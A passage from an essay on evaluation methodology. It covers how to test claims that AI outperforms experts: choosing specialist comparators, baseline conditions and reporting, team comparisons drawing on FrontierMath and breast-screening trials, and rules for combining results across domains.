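The difference can be just as large with real people. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list, people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant subject scored 81.2%, while equally qualified people from other subjects scored 21.9%. A system that scored 50% could be far better at physics than a biologist.

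Beating the same person in every field supports the claim that no human knows or can do as much as the system. It doesn't show that anyone should prefer the system to an expert, because a client with a legal problem can go to a lawyer. A test of whether AI "outperforms experts across fields" therefore needs to compare it with specialists in each field.

Testers also have to decide how narrowly to define a specialist. A tax lawyer will beat the average lawyer on tax questions, so splitting law into ten domains makes the human experts in each harder to beat. A sensible rule is to recruit the kind of person who would normally get the work. If hospitals send a certain scan to a specialist in chest imaging, comparing the AI with a general radiologist sets too low a standard.

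### Tools, time, pay and preparation

A tester can give people and the AI identical conditions, or let both work in their usual way. Identical conditions are better for comparing ability, and usual conditions are better for finding out who does the job better. Usual conditions can differ a lot between the two sides. Taking away usual tools can also distort the comparison, since an accountant would do the job much worse without a spreadsheet. In one ARC Prize experiment, only the AI had tools. GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

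Time limits matter less if people stop early. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, players had at most 30 minutes per game, and staff prompted them to finish after 20. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. The pay may partly explain this. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, so they could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with very little effort. The others may still have given up on games they could have solved, in which case the failure rate partly reflects how willing they were to keep trying.

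Experts have even less reason to try hard if the fee is far below what they usually charge. A bonus for accuracy helps, as long as it doesn't reward skipping the difficult tasks.

Experts may need time to prepare, which is easy to overlook because a model doesn't appear to need any. The model's training may have covered most of the published work on a topic, while a specialist may not have read about it for years. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of judgement in machine-learning research, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field of their task and writing a short literature review. The experts saw only a summary of the problem at that stage, so they could refresh their knowledge without starting the task early.

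### What a report on the baseline should contain

Published baselines often fall short of these standards. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed research on measurement and AI evaluation and drew up a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 baselines from evaluations of AI models and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons between people and AI, even though developers often call their models "super-human".

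*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and raises several of the same concerns. Drawing on Wei and colleagues, it warns that small samples give noisy baselines and recommends calculating the necessary sample size in advance. Recruitment can also introduce bias. Testers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare. Participants need suitable incentives and enough time, and reports should give the same summary statistics and measures of uncertainty for their scores as for the model's. Some developers write that a model is "above human average" without saying which humans they mean.

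To meet STREAM's minimum for a human baseline, a report must give the number of participants, their qualifications, summary statistics for their scores, the time they had, and the resources they could use. For experts, qualifications means their field and their education or relevant experience. For full credit, the report must also cover how the developer recruited and motivated participants, how long they actually spent on a typical question, how uncertain the scores are, and how the human test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison.

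These rules cover only reporting, so a developer who tests five unmotivated students could earn full credit for describing them fully. Even so, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found noticeable differences between STREAM's criteria and the contents of three leading AI models' reports from spring 2025.

Although STREAM is about chemistry and biology, its list works for any domain. In the template's invented claim, "the median licensed practitioner" could become:

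In each domain, the tester randomly selects 40 registered practitioners who have held a licence for at least five years, and compares the AI with their median score. Each person works alone on tasks from their own specialty, with web search and their usual reference works and software, but no generative AI. They get an hour to practise with the test interface, two hours per task, their normal hourly fee and a bonus for accuracy. The tester reports how many people declined or dropped out.

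### TasteVal: the best of about three

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI chooses machine-learning experiments and interprets the results. They recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each of the eight tasks had at least two experts, and the average was three. Every expert and every model gave instructions to the same AI coding agent, which wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

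The expert baseline for each task is the best human attempt. The main result is the amount of computing this baseline needs to reach a certain score, divided by the amount the model needs. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, this ratio was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt.

The human benchmark combines the best attempts at each task, which came from different specialists, so it is harder to beat than the median. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs per task for the models, so they compared typical AI performance with the best human performance. The people also had larger budgets, averaging $9,123 per run against $282 for Opus 5.5. An AI win under these conditions is stronger evidence than a win by the best of six AI runs would have been.

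It is not evidence about the best researchers in the world, though, because the best of three experts stands on average at the 75th percentile of the group the testers recruited from (by the *n*/(*n* + 1) rule). The people in this group were probably well above the average machine-learning researcher, but nobody has measured by how much. The figure of 2.3 is also somewhat indirect. A model gets no extra credit for going beyond the experts' best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and converted the result into expert units.

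A baseline is closely tied to the conditions the experts worked under. In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from the model on four of the tasks, because real research rarely comes with a clear score. The experts had been able to see the rule. Opus 5.0's ratio to their performance fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, the lower figure can't show how the model compares with people who also can't see the rule. To find that out, they would have to test the experts again without it.

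### ARC-AGI-3: the median of those who succeeded

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that humans can solve 100% of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The 100% means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game solved it. ARC Prize revised or dropped the games that failed this test, so the figure had to be 100%.

The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it leaves out players who got stuck.

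The game sp80 shows how much the choice of players matters. Twelve people played it and two finished all six levels, so the baseline for the last level comes from those two. The median player finished only two levels. Later levels count for more, so the first two carry only 3 of the 21 points of weight, and this player could score at most 14%. The forum user momom2 criticised the method on similar grounds and roughly estimated from the published graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80% on the whole benchmark.

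Leaving out the failures is a flaw for some claims but not others. At launch, it made the gap between people and AI look larger than it was, because a typical person would have scored well below 100%. Now that AI is ahead, it makes the test stricter. ARC Prize reports that Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Since the baseline includes only successful players, Astra's lead over the typical player must be even larger.

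ARC Prize's human baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, but a lucky early choice could give that player an unbeatable route. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the maximum credit for a single level. These changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI. Neither baseline supports a claim about experts, because ARC Prize didn't select players for their skill at puzzles.

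### GPQA: two groups of experts, two verdicts

The expert baseline for GPQA Diamond differs by more than 11 points depending on which experts took the test. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 69.7% for PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited, alongside 81.2% for people with or pursuing PhDs in the subject.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its model o1 was the first to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond. That claim depended on which of the two groups of experts o1 was compared with. It scored 77.3%, about eight points above OpenAI's own recruits but four below the other group. The announcement mentions that the recruits had PhDs but not how many there were, how long they had or how much they were paid, so it would not have met STREAM's minimum. OpenAI sensibly cautioned that o1 wasn't more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

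The specialists' score of 81.2% may be too high. The questions have four options, so blind guessing would score 25%, yet the qualified people from other subjects scored 21.9%. This suggests that the benchmark's creators kept questions that outsiders tended to get wrong. If they also favoured questions that specialists tended to get right, that selection raised the specialists' score, and OpenAI's later recruits may be the fairer sample. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the questions with one group of experts and measuring the baseline with another.

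The dispute no longer affects the verdict on this benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives a third figure for PhD experts, 65%, and reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which is well above all three expert figures.

### Should the experts have AI help?

Suppose experts working alone score 70, the AI alone scores 80, and experts using the AI score 88. The AI outperforms the experts working alone but not those using it, so a claim that AI outperforms experts has to specify whether the experts could use the AI.

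If the tester bars the experts from using AI, the claim is about how AI compares with human skill without AI. This is the traditional comparison, and STREAM's example text for an expert baseline uses it, allowing unrestricted internet access but no AI assistance. The result stays meaningful for years because people's skill without AI changes slowly, but fewer and fewer professionals may work that way.

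If experts may use the AI tools they normally use, a win for the AI system means that a client would do better with it than with a professional working the way professionals do now. This is a harder test, and its result goes out of date quickly because each new model can raise the experts' score as well as the AI's. The tester therefore has to record which tools the experts used and when.

The most demanding comparison is with experts who can use the AI system being tested. Experts who beat the AI alone are adding something it lacks, while experts who lose to it are making its answers worse, perhaps by overruling it when it is right. Results so far are mixed. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a study in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews of evidence more accurately than either did alone. They also cite an experiment on creative work in which experts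 did worse when a language model wrote the main draft, because they stuck too closely to its ideas. The effect of AI help therefore depends on how people use it, and a tester who gives experts an unfamiliar tool without training may be measuring their inexperience with it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the field pays too much attention to contests between AI alone and people alone. They want more tests of how much people can achieve with AI, partly because benchmarks influence what developers build, and contests encourage them to build replacements for workers. Their argument is about which question deserves more research, and they accept that tests of AI alone answer a different question and are still necessary in areas such as self-driving cars.

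A tester can also allow AI for only one part of a job. In TasteVal, experts had an AI agent to write code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This isolates the skill that Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure, but it also limits what they can claim. Opus 5.5 showed better experimental judgement than experts did without AI help, but the test doesn't show whether it would beat the same people if they could discuss their ideas with a chatbot.

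The tester also has to be able to enforce a ban on AI, because someone who takes the test at home can easily paste a question into a chatbot. If enough participants do so, the supposedly human baseline moves towards the AI's score, and a system that is far ahead of unaided experts may appear only to match them. Supervised sessions cost more, but without them the tester may not know whether the AI was compared with unaided experts or with experts using AI.

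## Using a team of experts as the comparator

Expert work is often done by a team. Most European countries have two people read each screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. A consensus or arbitration step should then settle whether to call the woman back for tests. An AI system that reads mammograms better than one radiologist may still do worse than the team that reads them now.

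A team is also the right comparator when the AI system consists of multiple agents working together, like those OpenAI used on its Navier–Stokes problem. If such a system beats a mathematician working alone, part of its advantage comes from having more workers, and a group of mathematicians would have some of that advantage too.

A team is too strict a comparator for work that one person normally does. Few patients get three doctors' opinions on a sore throat, so a system that does worse than a panel of three could still do better than the one doctor a patient would have seen.

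### How much a team should gain

Suppose three experts each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, so one expert's mistake on a question doesn't make the others more likely to get it wrong. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. All three are wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, so at least one is right 99.2% of the time.

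The 99.2% is useful only if the team can tell which member is right, and an AI system given several attempts has the same problem. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows cancer, the team could act whenever any member says yes, but false alarms would add up too. If each expert raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy patients, the team would raise one on 27.1% of them (1 − 0.9³). If the team went by majority vote, it would raise one on only 2.8%.

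Real experts' errors are rarely independent. Some tasks are harder than others, so people tend to fail on the same ones. Experts with the same training may also make the same mistakes, such as missing a rare disease that none of them has seen. In the table, each expert still averages 80%, and only the pattern of errors changes.

| Pattern of errors | One expert | Majority of three | At least one of three |
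|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all tasks equally hard | 80% | 89.6% | 99.2% |
| Half the tasks certain, half with a 60% chance | 80% | 82.4% | 96.8% |
| Everyone fails the same 20% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Voting can make a team less accurate than its individual members. If three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

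Experts' errors can overlap a lot, as they do in reading mammograms. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that for 23% of the cancers that screening found in Norway, only one of the two radiologists had given a positive score. If two equally good readers missed cancers independently, that figure would imply that each catches about 87% of cancers and that the two together miss fewer than 2%. Yet screening programmes miss between 15% and 35% of cancers, according to Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*. Readers overlook some of these cancers, and others don't show on the image, so a second reader can't find them.

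A team that discusses a problem can do better than a vote among its members, because someone who has found a proof can show it to the others, but it can also do worse if the most senior person is confidently wrong. The only way to find out how good a team is at a task is to test the team on that task.

### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI did this for mathematics with FrontierMath, its benchmark of original problems that range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields medallists. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts competed at MIT in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code but couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received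 $150.

Seven problems were general, and the other 16 covered topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The organisers mainly wanted to compare reasoning, but a model can draw on far more mathematics than any one person, so they chose problems that needed less background knowledge or suited the participants' fields. This gave the people some advantage.

The average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting and with one attempt per problem, solved 22%. The eight teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

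The model solved five of the 23 problems, the average team solved about 4.4, and the eight teams together solved eight. Teams generally solved between three and six, so a team at the top of that range beat the model by one problem. These gaps are small with only 23 problems, and Epoch AI considered the model and the average team roughly level. The model solved no problem that all eight teams had missed.

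If each team had independently had a 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight teams together would have solved about 81% of the problems (1 − 0.81⁸). They solved 35%, so they must largely have solved the same ones. The results look much as they would if eight problems had been solvable in the time available and the other 15 had been too hard for every team. Each team would then have solved just over half of the solvable problems, and a similar ninth team would have added very little.

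Neither figure is clearly the right human baseline. The 19% is probably a little low, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields. The 35% is too generous, because it counts up to eight human attempts at a problem and only one by the model. Epoch AI estimated the baseline for this set of problems at 20% to 30%. It also reweighted the results to match the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark, which raised the average team to about 30% and the any-team figure to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, when its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%, so the reweighted human figures are probably too high as well.

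Separate runs of one AI model overlap in much the same way. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 of the hardest problems each solved six but together solved only eight different ones. Independent runs would together have solved about 11.

Much stronger models have replaced o4-mini since the competition. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* notes that a new version of the benchmark, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the answer key was wrong for any of the 23 competition problems, a team or the model could have lost credit for a correct answer.

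### Committees on a capability scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also used the any-team score of 35% as one of the data points when it compared AI models with groups of people on a capability scale. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the original scale for models only. Their method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from results on many benchmarks, so it can compare models that never took the same test.

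On this scale, domain experts score 2.54, a committee of domain experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5 scores 2.81. At face value, these scores put GPT-5 above the individual expert but below the committee.

The committee's position depends on just two numbers. The first is 35% on FrontierMath, but the Lab defines a committee's score as a majority vote or an average team score, and the average team scored 19%. Using 19% would lower the committee's position, which is only 0.16 above GPT-5's. The second is 79.6% on PRBench Finance, a set of professional finance tasks, but this is how often human experts agreed with one another, not how well a team of them did the tasks.

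The groups also took different tests. The domain experts' scores come from GPQA Diamond and MMLU, and the top performers' from MATH and GeoBench. Neither group shares a benchmark with the committee, so the 0.43 gap between experts and committees doesn't measure what experts gain by working together. Measuring that would require the same experts to work alone and in teams on comparable tasks. The Lab wants more data on small groups, partly because individual scores are not the limit of what people can achieve.

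### Breast screening with one reader and with two

The evidence is much better for breast screening. In the UK, two readers decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where one or more people make the final decision. Some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall. Researchers report sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom a reader recalls, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the reader doesn't recall.

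AI used to do worse than both individual experts and teams. Freeman and colleagues reviewed studies that compared 36 AI systems with radiologists' original decisions. Of these systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two or more radiologists.

A newer Google system did much better in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five UK screening services. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. The sensitivities look low because they count cancers found up to 39 months later. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a specificity up to five percentage points lower as "noninferior", meaning not worse by an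 amount that matters. The AI had better sensitivity and noninferior specificity compared with the first reader, the second reader and the final consensus.

That sounds like a win over the team as well as the individual, but the numbers per 1,000 women look less decisive:

| Who decides | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 7.5 | About 47 |
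| Final decision of the human team | 8.0 | About 32 |
| AI alone | 9.3 | About 56 |

The human team improves on the first reader mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Per 1,000 women, the AI recalled 1.8 more with cancer and nine more without it than the first reader did. Compared with the team, it recalled 1.3 more with cancer and 24 more without. A five-point margin for specificity would allow almost 50 extra false alarms per 1,000 women, and Kelly and colleagues themselves warn that specificity can hide clinically important differences. Whether the AI beat the team depends on whether finding 1.3 more cancers justifies 24 more unnecessary recalls.

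Some of the additional cancers might not have been diagnosed earlier. The AI recalled 25% of the women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds, but it marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those cases. Doctors following up the wrong spot might have found nothing.

Kelly and colleagues chose the first reader as their main comparator because they thought this gave the fairest comparison with a typical human reader. At four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the second reader's score doesn't show how well a person does alone. The first reader is the right comparator for a claim that AI reads mammograms better than a radiologist, but a claim that AI could replace the whole process needs to be tested against the final decision.

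### Trials that put AI on the team

Most of the trials test a workflow that combines AI with radiologists. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with the same Google system, using past mammograms from 45,602 women. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases.

| Pair and rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
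|---|---|---|
| Two people, recall if either says so | 55.7% | 91.3% |
| Two people, after arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |
| One person and AI, recall if either says so | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| One person and AI, after arbitration | 49.2% | 96.8% |

How a team reaches its decision can matter as much as who is on it. Under the either-reader rule, the pair with AI had almost ten percentage points more sensitivity, but also more false alarms. After arbitration, the two pairs were about equal. The arbitrators had rejected 2,307 of the AI's false alarms, but they had also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Readers reported that the AI flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits). They also knew that, unlike them, it couldn't compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones.

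*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of radiologists working with and without AI support in the screening of more than 460,000 women in Germany. The pairs with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for the pairs without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI, so the researchers had to adjust for possible differences between the cases read with and without it.

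A Swedish trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with AI or screening by two radiologists without it. The AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

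Another trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, went further by letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a person reading them. According to a summary by France's cancer agency, the Institut national du cancer, the detection rate was 7.3 per 1,000 with AI and 6.3 without, and radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower with AI. But recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to count as noninferior.

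Together these trials are good evidence that radiologists with AI can find more cancers than radiologists without it, but not that AI alone outperforms a team.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, began inviting women in November 2026, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. It plans to include 660,000 women and compares the usual two readers with two AI workflows. In one, AI replaces the second reader. In the other, it decides whether one or two people read the mammogram. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets the margins in advance. To count as better, a workflow has to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. That recall limit is far stricter than a five-point margin on specificity. At least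 two people will make every final decision that a woman has cancer, so the trial won't show how AI would do without them.

### Making the match fair

Each side should give one final answer per task. If a tester counts a problem as solved when any of eight teams solves it, the AI should get eight runs under the same rule. The tester also has to decide in advance how the team chooses its answer, since Warren and colleagues' results differed so much between the either-reader rule and arbitration. For a claim about breast screening, the comparator could be "two qualified readers who see the woman's earlier mammograms but use no AI, with a third who settles disagreements".

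The team should have the mix of skills it would have in practice. A group with no topologist will do badly at topology, so beating it shows little about what mathematicians can do. Using a larger team than is normal for the job makes the test stricter, which may suit a claim that AI outperforms any team but not a claim about normal practice.

If the AI system's agents can share notes, the people should be able to talk to one another. If each person records an answer before the discussion starts, the tester can calculate the individual scores, the majority vote and the team's final score from the same people, and see how much the discussion added. People may become attached to an answer once they have written it down, so if the result matters a lot, a few teams could skip this step to check whether it affects the final score.

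Time is harder to match. Each FrontierMath team had four and a half hours for 23 problems, or less than 12 minutes per problem, but with four or five members it had 18 to 22.5 person-hours in total. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, or roughly two to eight hours for all 23 if it did them one after another. Each team therefore had more total working time than the model, but it may not have been enough. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and Epoch AI thought that teams might do substantially better with more time. A tester can check whether more time helps by recording the team's answers at several points, for example after four hours, a day and a week.

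The cost of a team includes the work of resolving its disagreements. When AI replaced the second reader in the study by Warren and colleagues, ordinary readings fell by 46%, after allowing for mammograms the AI couldn't process, but arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283. The researchers assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading and still estimated a 40% saving in reading time. That estimate leaves out the price of the AI and the cost of follow-up tests. EDITH will measure what each workflow costs the health service.

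A tester who wants to give the AI and the team equal budgets has to choose between the AI's budget and the team's. The cost of a few AI runs might cover only an hour of one expert's time, while a team's budget might cover hundreds of runs. The AI might win at the lower budget and lose at the higher one, so both are worth testing.

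## Combining domains into one verdict

In a test that covers several domains, the AI's lead in each domain is its score minus the score of its comparator, such as the median radiologist or a team of mathematicians. The lead is negative where the humans did better. In an invented test with a superiority margin of one point, the leads are 10 points in programming, 8 in accounting and 6 in law, but −4 in medicine and −12 in nursing. The AI outperforms the experts in a majority of domains (three of five) and on average (by 1.6 points), but not in every domain. Whether the claim holds depends on which of these standards the aggregation rule uses.

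### The rules and the claims they fit

| Rule | The AI outperforms experts if | Claim it fits | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every domain | Its lead reaches the margin in all domains | AI is better "at everything" | One domain where the lead falls short |
| Stated share | Its lead reaches the margin in a stated share of domains (more than half, for a majority) | AI is better "in most fields" | Too many domains where it falls short, such as 10 of 20 under a majority rule |
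| Equal average | The sum of its leads, divided by the number of domains, reaches the margin | AI is better "on average across fields" | An average below the margin, even if the AI wins most domains |
| Weighted average | Each lead times its domain's weight, added up, reaches the margin (the weights add up to 1) | AI is better on average per hour of work, or per dollar of wages | A weighted average below the margin |
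| Weighted share | The domains where its lead reaches the margin carry more than half the weight | AI is better at "most economically valuable work" | Those domains carry half the weight or less |
| Generalised mean | A chosen mean of its results relative to the experts' is above 1 by the margin | AI is better overall and has no serious weakness | A mean below that level |

These conditions assume that the leads are exact. Measured leads are partly luck, so each rule also needs its own significance test.

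Bostrom's "practically every field" falls between the first two rows, and a tester has to turn it into a number, such as 19 domains out of 20. OpenAI's charter fits the weighted share better than the weighted average, because a system with an enormous lead in programming could have a positive weighted average while doing worse than people at most paid work.

The rules differ mainly in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a strong result in one domain can offset a weak one in another. An equal average allows full compensation, so each point gained in programming offsets a point lost in nursing. The every-domain rule allows none. Under a majority rule, the size of a win or loss doesn't matter. A large win in programming can't make up for losing three of the five domains, and the AI could lose nursing by 80 points and still pass by winning three others.

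### Generalised means

Some rules allow partial compensation. The generalised mean of *n* positive scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ is

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The tester chooses the exponent *p*, and a lower *p* lets high scores compensate less for low ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* for each score. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

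For scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 280/4 = 70. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 90 × 90 × 90 × 10, or about 52. The harmonic mean is 4 / (3/90 + 1/10) = 30.

| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 | 30 | 10 |
| 90, 90, 90, 20 | 72.5 | 62 | 48 | 20 |
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The first and third systems have the same arithmetic mean. Raising the weak score from 10 to 20 adds only 2.5 points to the arithmetic mean but 18 to the harmonic mean. A developer judged by the harmonic mean therefore has a strong reason to work on the weakest domain.

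All these figures summarize the AI's scores without comparing them with the experts'. If experts score 95, 95, 95 and 5 on the same four tests, the AI's lowest score, 10, is the only one that beats them.

To test superiority, the tester has to apply the mean to the AI's results relative to the experts'. Ratios work for this, but leads don't, because they can be negative and the geometric and harmonic means need positive numbers. Here, the AI's scores divided by the experts' are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 2. Their geometric mean is 1.14, which suggests that the AI is 14% better. But the tester could just as reasonably compare errors. The AI makes twice as many errors as the experts in three domains and slightly fewer in the fourth. Dividing the experts' errors by the AI's gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.06, with a geometric mean of 0.60, which puts the AI far behind. Anyone who uses a generalised mean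 therefore has to fix both *p* and the type of ratio in advance.

### The dispute over AGI scores

The main public argument about whether strong domains can compensate for weak ones concerns scores that compare AI with educated adults, but it also applies to comparisons with experts. *A Definition of AGI*, whose first author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, divides intelligence into ten domains worth up to 10 points each. A total of 100% means AGI.

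| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) used the scores from the first version of the paper but objected to the plain average, because high scores in knowledge and mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati instead calculated the generalised mean for values of *p* from 1 down to −1 and averaged the results. This lowered GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%.

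These scores are out of date. The *A Definition of AGI* website gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The disagreement over how to combine domains doesn't depend on which models are scored.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of Fourati's point. They write that their total "could be misleading", since a system could score 90% and still be crippled by having no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the scores by domain. They defend equal weights because these reward breadth. The average also reflects partial progress. Under the strictest rule, which takes the lowest domain score as the total, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, although GPT-5 was clearly more capable. Fourati rejects this rule for a similar reason, because the total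 changes only when the weakest domain improves.

Fourati's 24% depends heavily on how the calculation treats that one zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and Fourati gets 16% for GPT-5 by replacing its zero with one millionth. Replacing it with 1% would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the final score from 24% to about 36%, though a memory that worked 1% of the time would be little better than none. Keeping the floor at one millionth but averaging only from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1 would raise the final score to about 46%.

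Fourati supports the lower scores by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where one version of the model scored about 18% and another about 10%. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it, so percentages on two tests can differ even if both measure the same ability.

The more important question is whether a weak faculty limits the others. Fourati cites research showing that poor working memory can hold back reasoning and learning in people. If storage is a similar bottleneck, improving it should raise the overall score a lot. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0% to 30% would lift its arithmetic mean by only three points, to 61%, but its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Yet GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics despite scoring 4 out of 10 for working memory and 0 for storage, so those tests didn't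 show the bottleneck seen in people.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that models use strengths to compensate for weaknesses, for example by holding a whole project in a very large working memory because they can't store it permanently. The researchers expect this workaround to fail on work that takes days or weeks.

For a claim about experts, a tester can avoid much of this dispute by testing fields of work instead of mental faculties. A system's score in law will reflect how much poor memory hurts its legal work, even with help from a large working memory or a good harness, provided that some of the tasks last long enough for memory to matter.

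### A profile instead of a total

In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each, they propose reporting the percentage of people in a human sample that the system outperforms. The framework does not combine these percentages into an overall score.

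Percentiles partly solve the problem of combining scores on different scales, because the 80th percentile in any cognitive faculty means that the system did better than 80% of the sample. Testers don't have to decide how many points in reasoning equal a point in attention. To test a claim about experts, they could use the same method with a sample of specialists in each field.

To decide whether a system "exceeds" people across "most domains", a legislator has to apply a rule to the system's profile. Burnell and colleagues come close to an every-domain rule when they describe what different profiles would mean. They say that a system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations, and that one above the median in all ten would match the abilities of at least half the sample.

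Many capable people would fail that second standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them (0.5¹⁰). The true share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

### Does general intelligence require strength everywhere?

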